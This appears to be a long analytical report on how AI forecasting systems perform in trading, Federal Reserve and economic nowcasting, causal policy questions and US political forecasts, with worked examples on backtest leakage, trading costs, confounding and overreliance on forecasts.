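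An agent can make money just by holding shares while the market rises. Wang therefore estimated how much of each return came from the market as a whole and from well-known investing styles, such as favouring shares that have recently done well. The remainder, called alpha, might reflect skill at picking shares. No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, market and style accounted for 78% of the return.

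A year of trading is too short to rule out a small alpha, but Wang also compared the gain from each decision with what the agent would have gained by choosing a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill, and this was not significantly better than chance. The agents tended to buy shares with the most positive news, but positive news had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. In tests with two of the models, the agents earned just as much without headlines.

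These were small and mid-size models, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might do better. A buyer who sees a better result should first check the timing of the data, because a small error can create a large false profit. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share for one day after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade in 2026 when headlines were matched to prices by date, but lost 6.7 basis points per trade when they were matched by the minute and trades were made at the next opening. The apparent profit came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. Matching by date had let the rule trade on them at prices set before they were published.

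### Live trading in 2026

Live trading avoids these leaks, but measuring skill this way takes a long time. In *LiveMACE* (2026), five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, traded shares and cryptocurrencies with pretend money for about 30 days.

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above cash divided by the volatility of that return, both expressed per year. Wang found that the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 3.9 wide for a typical run of about a year. Investors therefore can't distinguish a ratio of 1, which most funds would be happy with, from zero after a year. Detecting it reliably would take nearly eight years, by the same power calculation as for forecasting questions. One month of returns would give an interval more than three times as wide as a year's.

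*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two much larger groups of agents, both run by the researchers' own company. In the group that used real money, 3,505 accounts traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise by about 4.8% between purchase and sale for the account to break even.

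Starting in June, the other group traded at live prices, mostly with pretend money. In one week in August, 15% of its agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. By late July the agents had lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. Most of the agents used Qwen models and followed strategies that customers had written, so their losses aren't a fair test of the best AI forecasters. But Barton and colleagues gave leading models 416 situations that the agents had faced, and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. A stronger model alone may therefore not make such a system profitable.

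### How costs can wipe out a real edge

A forecaster can be right more often than chance and still lose money. Suppose a pension fund buys an AI system that predicts whether a share will rise or fall by the next day. The share always moves 2% in one direction or the other, and the system is right 55% of the time. Before costs, each trade earns an average of

0.55 × 2% − 0.45 × 2% = 0.20%, or 20 basis points

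The fund would need about 780 independent forecasts to establish that the system is better than a coin flip. To profit from a forecast, the fund has to open a position and close it a day later, paying trading costs on both orders.

Wang's benchmark uses a realistic formula for these costs. Each order costs 5 basis points, plus a tenth of the overnight change in the share price, plus an amount for how far the order moves the price. That amount equals the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading. The table assumes a volatility of 2% and an overnight change of 0.5%, and gives costs and results in basis points.

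| Order as a share of daily trading | Cost of both orders | Average result per trade | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 24 | −4 | 56% |
| 0.25% | 40 | −20 | 60% |
| 1% | 60 | −40 | 65% |

If the fund used all its money for the smallest trades on 250 days a year, the forecasts would appear to earn 50%, but the fund would lose 10% (ignoring compounding). Larger orders do worse because they push the price further against the fund.

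Trading less often reduces costs, but it only helps if the system can also predict larger moves over longer periods. In Barton's second group, positions held for at least a day had a median return of 0.23%, while those held for under an hour lost 0.15%. Agents may have closed losing positions sooner, so this difference may not mean that holding positions longer improves returns.

### Founders' profit claims

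Some founders say they earn far more than these tests would suggest. Alexander met one who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling shares so that market-wide movements cancel out. Alexander believes them, and their companies, Preseen and FutureSearch, have good tournament records, but he provides no account statements or audit.

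If the first claim is true and describes the founder's only account, luck is an unlikely explanation. With fair bets and no fees, the average account breaks even, so at most about one in 57,000 could grow from $35 to $2 million. However, an exchange with enough customers could produce such a winner by chance, and people mostly hear about the winners. The profit could also have come from speed rather than forecasting skill, for example from trading on an official figure seconds after its release.

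A convincing record would come directly from the exchange or broker and be checked by an independent auditor. It would cover every account and strategy the company has tried, including abandoned ones, and list all deposits, withdrawals and trades. Profits would be net of fees and borrowing costs. For the share portfolio, the auditor would also need several years of daily returns to separate alpha from returns due to market movements and investment style.

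The record should also include how much money the strategy can handle. Tiwari and colleagues found that language models added the most information to prices in markets with few participants. Somebody starting with $35 can exploit those markets, but a pension fund's orders would move the price before the fund could invest a useful amount.

### Federal Reserve decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of the Federal Reserve's rate decisions from an AI system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters. This account comes from Good Judgment, which competes with AI forecasters. The newspaper backtested the system on meetings since November 2024, with controls to keep out later information. The AI did about as well as the market, and the newspaper concluded that it "at least does not perform worse".

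The system seems to have matched the market partly by using market prices. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed two of them as starting points: Polymarket, a prediction market, and FedWatch, which turns futures prices into odds. A bank that already watches those prices would learn little from such a forecast.

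Matching the market on these decisions is also easier than it sounds, because the outcome is often obvious in advance. Before the July 2026 meeting, all 29 analysts whose previews Cooper had seen expected no change (Cooper, 2026, *Fed Preview*). The Fed held only about 14 scheduled meetings between November 2024 and June 2026, and those with obvious outcomes can't be used to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

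Good Judgment says that its superforecasters beat both the AI and the market. Its main example is from September 2025, when they gave a 100% chance of a Fed rate cut. The market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% before it caught up. The Fed did cut. But a 100% forecast scores only 0.0064 Brier points better than a 92% forecast if the Fed cuts, and 0.1536 points worse if it doesn't. Saying 100% was the better choice only if the true chance was above 96%, and nobody can tell from one meeting whether it was.

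The Financial Times's earlier comparisons are better evidence. Good Judgment quotes them in two articles. *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* cites an analysis in which Superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures on Fed decisions in 2024–2025, and *'Superforecasters' tend to beat the market* cites another saying they were also ahead in 2023. Good Judgment did not do the analysis, although it chose which articles to promote.

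In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Good Judgment's superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of four central banks. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.102 and Polymarket had 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment and gives no confidence interval. The comparison uses 1,756 daily forecasts, but they concern only 25 outcomes.

One Fed decision can change such a result completely. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) said in December 2025 that superforecasters would finish the year about twice as accurate as the market if the Fed cut rates that week. They gave a cut a 99% chance, and the Fed did cut. If it hadn't, that forecast alone would have added about 0.12 to their average score for the year's eight meetings, more than their entire average in Karvetski's comparison.

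Markets can beat human forecasters too. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which Kalshi did better than professional forecasters. Even so, the superforecasters probably have a small advantage over futures, since that advantage has appeared in several years and an outside newspaper measured it. There is much less evidence that they beat a current AI system.

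An AI forecast of a rate decision can also go out of date within minutes. Before the Fed's October 2025 meeting, futures implied about a 90% chance of a cut in December, but only 64% after the chair told reporters that a cut was far from certain, according to MNI's *Fed Review-Oct 2025* (2025). An AI forecaster that had finished searching an hour earlier would have missed the drop.

Interest rates further ahead are hard to predict, even for the people who set them. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the "dot plot", which shows where Fed officials expect rates to go, is probably more trouble than it is worth. A government planning several years of borrowing should therefore test its budget against a range of rates, even if an AI has a good record of predicting the rate set at the next meeting.

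### Inflation, growth and employment

AI forecasters have more scope with economic figures than with market prices, because traders who expect inflation to rise can't remove the rise by buying in advance. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models with web search could nowcast 16 US indicators, which means estimating a figure for the current or latest period before its official release. The models made new estimates every hour for figures released between December 2025 and May 2026.

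The benchmark was the median estimate of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The main score gives more weight to figures that have moved share prices in the past. A forecaster scores zero if it does as well as the economists and above zero if it does better. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three scored lower.

A system that copied the economists' median would score zero. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it. The score also depends on how share prices moved just after each release. Other factors affect those movements too, which pulls every forecaster's score toward zero and makes real differences harder to see.

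The models forecast production and housing better than the economists did, perhaps because related data come out more often and give systems that can search new information to use. They did worse on inflation and consumer spending. Two measures of inflation and one of retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

The team also simulated a $1 bet every hour on prediction markets. Three of the four models earned more on economic growth than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast would have, while the Cleveland Fed's nowcast beat all four on inflation. These results are based on very few outcomes. For example, GPT-5's 1,423 bets in one period all depended on the same growth figure.

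A later test shows why an AI forecaster should be cautious about disagreeing with professionals. If economists expect inflation of 3.0%, a model predicts 3.4% and the official figure is 3.1%, the model is right that inflation would be higher than expected, but its forecast is less accurate than the economists'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this kind of mistake in July and August 2026. On a scale based on past surprises, its forecasts differed from the economists' median by an average of 0.97, while the actual figures differed by 0.62. It also got the direction right only 38% of the time.

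When the team had one copy of the model do research and another check it, the average departure fell to 0.26, the direction was right 54% of the time, and the score rose from −0.080 to 0.020. The test covered only two months, but a finance ministry could get some of the same benefit by moving only part of the way from the economists' median to the AI's estimate. It can use earlier releases to choose how far to move.

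None of this shows whether AI can spot a turning point, such as the start of a recession, when a government most needs a good forecast. In ordinary months, a forecaster can do well by assuming that recent trends will continue, but that assumption fails at a turning point. No published live test of current systems appears to cover a turning point, and backtests on 2008 or 2020 are no substitute because the models' training data describes both.

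The live test includes one sharp change. GPT-5's estimate of annual inflation in March 2026 stayed near 2.7% until 8 April, then jumped to about 3% and stayed close to the official figure, which was published two days later. The team links the jump to new data on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Fed meeting, which came out that day. The system updated quickly, but the month it was estimating had already ended. A ministry should therefore ask for the system's score on months when the economists were badly wrong, and for the date its forecast changed.

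### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can also help make it come true. Suppose the chance that a partner country's government defaults on its debt is 10% plus half the chance that lenders assign to a default. If lenders estimate 20%, the actual chance is 10% + 10% = 20%, so they are right. Then a widely used AI forecaster puts the chance at 40%. If lenders believe it, they demand higher interest, which strains the government's budget and raises the actual chance to 30%. The forecast was 20 points too high before lenders read it and is 10 points too high afterwards. A ministry that keeps such a forecast private does less harm and gets a cleaner test of the forecast's accuracy.

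Other forecasts can prevent what they predict. A war warning does this when it leads to successful mediation, and a recession warning can do it if a central bank responds by cutting rates in time.

The effects are larger when many firms act on similar models. In Barton's real-money group, every account used the same Qwen model. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Their portfolios also became more alike over the 21 days. Some overlap was inevitable with only 12 coins to choose from, and human traders also rush into memecoins together. The study had no comparison group with a mix of models, so it cannot show how much of the rush came from using the same model.

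Agents can also converge because they see the same information. The second group saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. The third- and fourth-ranked assets were otherwise alike, but agents were 1.75 times as likely to buy the third, which was on the list. Firms that use different models with the same data service could therefore make the same trades.

In the earlier example, an order for 0.01% of a day's trading moved the price by 2 basis points. If 400 firms receive the same forecast and each places an order of that size, their orders total 4% of the day's trading and, by the same formula, move the price by 40 basis points, twice what the forecast was worth before costs. If the forecast is wrong, the firms will all want to sell at once, and the price will fall further than any of them planned for.

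A fund cannot find this danger in its own backtest because the backtest leaves out the other 399 firms' orders. The fund should ask the supplier how many clients receive the same forecasts, how quickly they trade on them and how much money they have at stake.

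## Forecasting the effects of policy

An investor can profit from knowing that a government will default on its debt, but the government needs to know how it could prevent the default. A forecast of what will happen doesn't show that. Likewise, from an accurate 8% forecast of civil war, a foreign ministry can't learn whether mediators would halve the risk or leave it unchanged. ForecastBench and Metaculus score forecasts against what happened, so a system could rank first on both without being able to predict what would have happened under a different policy.

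### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of forecast. In the table, Y is an outcome such as war, and X is an action such as sanctions.

| Kind | What the ministry would be asking | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | How likely is war within a year? | P(Y) |
| Conditional | In crises where governments impose sanctions, how often does war follow? | P(Y given X) |
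| Causal | How likely would war be if we imposed sanctions, whatever the circumstances? | P(Y given do(X)) |

The effect of a policy is the difference between two causal forecasts, one with the policy and one without it. Comparing two conditional forecasts can give a very different answer, because governments choose when to act.

Suppose half of all crises are severe. Sanctions follow 80% of severe crises and 20% of mild ones. The risk of war in a severe crisis is 30% without sanctions and 20% with them. In a mild crisis, it is 10% without sanctions and 5% with them. The results for 1,000 crises would be as follows.

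| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crises | 80 wars in 400 crises (20%) | 30 wars in 100 crises (30%) |
| Mild crises | 5 wars in 100 crises (5%) | 40 wars in 400 crises (10%) |
| All crises | 85 wars in 500 crises (17%) | 70 wars in 500 crises (14%) |

Sanctions lower the risk of war in both severe and milder crises. War follows 17% of sanctioned crises and 14% of the others, but sanctioned crises have the higher rate only because most of them were severe to begin with. War would follow 12.5% of crises (the average of 20% and 5%) if governments always imposed sanctions and 20% if they never did, so sanctions reduce the risk by 7.5 percentage points on average, although the raw comparison makes them appear to raise it by 3.

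An ordinary forecasting score would not reveal the mistake. A forecaster who gives 17% to sanctioned crises and 14% to the rest gets an average Brier score of 0.1308. One who gives the correct causal figures, 12.5% for sanctioned crises and 20% for the rest, scores 0.1336, which is worse than giving 15.5% to every crisis (0.1310). A ministry that chose its adviser by Brier score would pick the first forecaster, and could wrongly infer from the forecasts that sanctions cause wars.

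The wording of the question also matters. If an official asks, "What is the chance of war if we impose sanctions?", an AI forecaster could reasonably answer 17% or 12.5%, depending on how it interprets the question. The official should describe the crisis as it stands today and ask for the risk of war with and without sanctions imposed now.

Even then, as with the mediation missions, only one of the two answers can be checked against an outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows formally that the forecast can determine which one. For example, if the forecast gives a high risk of war without sanctions, the ministry will probably impose them.

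Imposing sanctions at random would solve the problem, because severe crises would then be equally common in both groups. But an 80% chance of detecting the 7.5-point effect would require about 375 crises in each group, and no government will decide on sanctions at random in 750 crises.

### Building a causal forecast from conditional ones

Alexander describes another approach, which researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to him. The forecaster splits the question by whatever else might affect the outcome, makes a conditional forecast for each combination, and then changes only the policy. In the sanctions example, the forecaster would estimate the risk of war separately for severe and mild crises and weight each by how common it is:

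risk with sanctions = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

risk without sanctions = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company already does something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

The method depends on including every important factor that influences both the policy and the outcome, and on measuring them well. Suppose the governments imposing sanctions know how severe each crisis is, but the ministry's records classify only four crises in five correctly. If the ministry splits the 1,000 crises by recorded severity, it finds an average war risk of 15.8% with sanctions and 15.6% without. It would conclude that sanctions don't affect the risk of war, even though it adjusted for the right factor.

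Adding more factors can also make the answer worse. If sanctions prevent wars by cutting a government's oil income, comparing only crises with the same oil income after the decision removes the effect the ministry wants to measure. The ministry should therefore include only factors that were settled before the decision, and ask the supplier for a list of the factors used.

### Rerunning history in simulated worlds

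AI systems have had trouble even with conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The institute does not appear to have published that test. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

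To measure this properly, the institute used Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization* in which rival nations build cities, trade and fight. A tester can save a game, change one thing and play on to see what the change did. IARPA proposed a similar test in 2017, based on reports of *Civilization* games.

In November, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill et al., 2026) reported the first large set of results. The researchers had software play eight games to turn 60 and then continue each game 1,000 times with different random events. If a nation lost its capital in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the true chance of losing it was 30%. The researchers could therefore score a forecast against that probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome.

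In the conditional test, 24 language models read a report on a game and answered a question about its future. They then received one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and answered again. The score is the average squared gap between the second forecast and the true probability given that fact, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 |
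| Base rate from the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True probability before the fact, left unchanged | 0.015 |

No model beat the base rate. When a new fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. For example, a model might start at 30% and jump to 70% when the new fact makes 45% the correct answer, which leaves it 25 points off instead of 15. Only 7 of the 24 models improved their forecasts on average.

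The third row of the table suggests that the models' biggest problem was their initial estimates. A forecaster who knew the original probabilities and ignored every new fact would have done far better than any of them. The models were also poor at plain Freeciv questions, where none beat the base rate on events of middling probability. However, they ran on low reasoning settings and were given one report of about 4,900 tokens, while the base rate drew on how other games had developed. The result is a reason for caution about how much AI models change their forecasts in response to new facts, but it doesn't establish how well a full AI forecaster handles conditional questions about politics.

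So far there has been only a small pilot of causal questions in Freeciv. In June, Lee and colleagues switched a nation's government to a republic in some games and gave a nation 500 extra gold in others. Adding a meaningless condition to the question barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 without it), but the real change of government raised it to 0.360, worse than answering 50% every time. The team calls these tests demonstrations, not a full benchmark.

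The larger causal test, in the November paper, used a simulated epidemic in four regions of 5,000 people each, with the disease spreading at a different rate in each region. The models received data from the first 20 days and forecast new infections over the next 20 and 40 days if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better.

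However, that baseline was easy to beat. On the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models did better than a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the report. A health ministry should therefore compare an AI forecast with an ordinary epidemic model. The test also scored forecasts of how many infections would occur with the vaccine, rather than how many the vaccine would prevent. A model that overestimated infections by 400 both with and without the vaccine would score badly even though its estimate of the vaccine's effect was exactly right.

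Alexander argues that the gap between plain, conditional and causal forecasting may be much the same in a game as in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. That may be true, but Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while a government facing sanctions can look for new trading partners or attack before the sanctions take effect. The ministry would have a reason to distrust a system's causal forecasts if it failed in Freeciv, but a system that succeeded there would still need to be tested on forecasts of what people do.

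### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists have measured thousands of causal effects by assigning people to treatments at random. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 US survey experiments. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others read something else, and both groups answer the same questions. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each version, and the team used the difference between the two sets of answers as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

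The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. The model's predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that were not public before its training cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain its accuracy. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies that tested many treatments side by side, but about as high as those for experts' pooled forecasts.

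But the model systematically overestimated the effects, which does not in itself lower the correlation. Suppose three messages would raise support for vaccination by 2, 4 and 6 points, and the model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, and a health ministry would correctly pick the third message. If it instead funds every message predicted to gain at least 5 points, it will also fund the second, which gains only 4. The ministry can correct for this by comparing the model's predictions with the results of past experiments and shrinking new predictions accordingly.

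These results support using a model to choose which leaflets or letters to try first. They are much weaker evidence about national policy, because a survey experiment usually records what people say shortly after reading something, and they may act differently a month later. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) examines field experiments, which measure real behaviour and so come closer to policy. But a scheme that succeeds in a field experiment may work less well when a government expands it. For example, job training may help 500 trainees get work partly by putting them ahead of other applicants, an advantage that disappears when everyone is trained.

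The effect of sanctions depends on a few leaders, their allies and their banks, and there is no archive of randomised trials to compare a forecast with. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated respondents are unreliable even as substitutes for people in experiments, and proposes using model predictions alongside human data. For a domestic policy, a ministry can follow that advice by using a model to narrow down the options and then running a trial in a few regions.

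### US democracy in 2026

The best recent comparison of human and AI forecasts on live political questions is *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy. It compares forecasts from 568 experts, Metaculus's human community, and three AI forecasters from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The experts have been too pessimistic in the past, so the group also adjusted their forecasts to correct for this.

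All the forecasts were close on several questions. For example, the chance that the president would suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court) in 2027–2028 ranged from 4% to 11%. They were far apart on others. The AI systems gave a 26% to 42% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, compared with 14% from the adjusted expert forecasts and 17% from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 45% chance that the administration would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028, while the experts and AI systems gave 11% to 24%.

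The comparison is less fair because the forecasts have different dates. Bright Line Watch's companion page, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), shows that Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, eight weeks later.

Some of the largest disagreements were about events that had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Metaculus gave 7%, while Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because a recently retired admiral had already filed to run for Congress. Metaculus resolved the question as "yes". FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled another question, to which Metaculus had given 13%.

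The same habit produced errors, or at least readings that the organisers rejected. Preseen put the probability that a state law protecting people from lawsuits meant to silence them would be repealed at 98%, and FutureSearch put it at 61%. Metaculus gave 3%, and Bright Line Watch did not accept that any past event qualified. A ministry that sees a surprisingly high probability should therefore first check whether the system is treating the event as having already happened.

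The correlation between Metaculus and the median AI forecast was 0.88 for 2027–2028, when nothing could have happened yet, compared with 0.30 for 2025–2026. Some of the agreement came from events that had already occurred once and that everyone expected to recur. Without those events, the correlation was 0.65.

Bright Line Watch also asked experts conditional questions. They gave a 79% chance that prosecutors would file charges if the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure. With about a 49% chance of such an announcement, the overall chance of charges is 39%. A forecaster who forgets to assume the announcement will answer 39% instead of 79%, and anyone who then multiplies that answer by 49% will get an overall risk of only 19%. FutureSearch made this kind of mistake in one of its written explanations, and the group suspects that some experts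 did too. The ministry can catch it with the consistency check for conditionals.

None of these questions measured the effect of a policy. Experts expected US democracy to score 72 out of 100 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Donald Trump does. But the state of American democracy before the election could affect both who wins and the 2032 rating. Part of the 23-point gap may therefore reflect the circumstances in which each candidate would win, as with severe and mild crises, rather than the effect of the winner. Readers could also mistake correlation for effect in Metaculus' *2026 US Midterm Elections*, which uses the heading "Electoral Consequences" to present how forecasts differ depending on which party controls Congress.

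The AI systems also differed in which period they used for base rates. For investigations of political opponents, some explanations used the frequency since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, and others used the frequency in 2025–2026. A longer period gives more cases, but it misleads if conditions have changed.

### AI progress, where past rates misled

Forecasts of AI progress are the clearest recent example, and the errors extend well beyond the 2022 tournament and the Millennium Problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

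In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews her careful forecast of the longest software tasks that the best AI could complete about half the time. Task length was measured by how long a human expert would take. In January 2026, the best AI could handle tasks of about five hours. That length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected progress had sped up, so she raised her forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model was estimated to have reached about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast was much too low.

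Small differences in a growth rate soon produce large differences in the result. A quantity that starts at five hours reaches 20 hours after a year if it doubles every six months, and 40 hours if it doubles every four months. A forecaster who averages the rate over many years will react late to an acceleration, even if every figure in the record is correct.

AI forecasters may have a general tendency to underestimate how high outcomes will go. In the Freeciv tests, Lee and colleagues asked models for a level that each quantity, such as a nation's number of cities, had only a 25% chance of exceeding. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded that level 56% of the time. In a similar test on real US measles records from 1928 to 1962, 82% of outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it. Models can also miss sudden falls. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a related Freeciv study, describes how they can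 fail by assuming that past patterns will continue through wars and conquests.

Raising every forecast of AI progress would be too simple a correction, because some forecasts have been too high. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an older analysis, found that forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in research publications. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

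The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of period. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time with data on work inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A labour ministry planning for job losses could therefore act too slowly if it relied on old benchmark trends, or overestimate the losses if it assumed that AI does as well at ordinary work as on benchmark tasks.

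Any policy that works will change the conditions behind the base rate. If a ministry introduces a retraining scheme, the old rate of return to work describes what happened without it. The ministry should ask the AI forecaster which years and measure its base rate comes from, and what it would forecast using only the most recent years. If the two forecasts differ widely, the forecast depends mainly on whether the recent change will last, so the ministry should ask for evidence about that.

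## How people come to trust a forecast too much or too little

Once the ministry has tested an AI forecaster, an official still has to decide how far to believe its forecast. She may trust it too much because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it properly, even when better evidence is available. Or she may trust it too little because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a person's judgment to a machine's, even when the machine has the better record.

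In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested automation bias with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Others had only the instruments, which were always right. People with the computer did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the computer failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when the instruments and their training contradicted them.

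*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of people trusting a forecaster too little. Participants saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. This is a problem for any honest forecaster of wars or elections, because officials who follow its work closely will see it make many mistakes.

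### Why forecasts invite overreliance

An official who reads that there is an 8% chance of civil war cannot check an instrument to see whether the forecast is wrong, as people in the flight simulator could with the computer. Several features of the forecast also make her more likely to accept it.

A forecast's precision can lead people to trust it too much. If an analyst says war is "unlikely", a colleague will probably ask what she means, whereas 8% looks like a measurement. Yet the supplier may have lowered that figure from 20% in a final correction, and it can take about 1,500 cases to tell a 2% forecast from a 4% one.

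The forecast also comes with a fluent explanation. A language model can write a persuasive case for almost any probability, and the official may, for example, see 8% above an explanation that the model wrote to support the original 20%.

Finally, the official can't find out within minutes that the system is bad, as a driver can with a navigation app. If the partner country stays at peace, she will remember the 8% forecast as a success, and after five peaceful years she may trust the system completely. But even if the real risk had been 20% every year, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of five peaceful years in a row.

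### Forecasting with an AI assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran the best-known trial of AI-assisted forecasting, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They randomly assigned 991 online participants to one of three chatbots and had them forecast six quantities due at the end of December, including the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea that month and the rouble's exchange rate.

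Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. One had instructions to follow the principles of superforecasting, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that would not give forecasts. Everyone had to use their chatbot at least once but could ignore its advice.

The table shows the average error of individual forecasts and of each group's median forecast, in units of the control group's spread on each question.

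| Chatbot | Individuals, all six questions | Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | Group median, all six | Group median, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Individuals' errors were 24% smaller with the helpful assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. This difference was not significant, although the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question. When asked directly about the refugees, the biased assistant gave a figure that was 471% too high, compared with 20% too high for the helpful assistant.

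Much of this is explained by one question, which asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people seem to have answered with something like Bitcoin's price, so the biased assistant's inflated numbers happened to move its users much closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the helpful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. On the rouble question, the biased assistant's users did worse than the control group.

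The study does not establish why even bad advice helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most participants had no idea how many commercial flights are in the air worldwide, and the assistant kept them from guessing wildly by giving them a rough magnitude. If so, the benefit would be smaller for an official who already knows the country and needs to estimate a probability, which can only fall between 0% and 100%.

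The trial was also limited because the assistants could not search the web. The control group had a chatbot too, so the trial cannot show how people would have done on their own. The team decided to remove the Bitcoin question only after seeing the results.

### When individuals improve and the group gets worse

A ministry that asks several analysts for their views should worry about the last column of the table. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the error of their median forecast. To see how both can happen, suppose 20,000 refugees will arrive and five analysts estimate the number.

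| | Estimates, in thousands | Average individual error | Median | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each analyst works alone | 5, 12, 21, 30, 42 | 11.2 | 21 | 1 |
| All consult the same biased assistant | 26, 27, 28, 29, 30 | 8 | 28 | 8 |

When the analysts work alone, they make large errors in both directions, which mostly cancel out. The assistant removes the worst guesses but makes every estimate too high.

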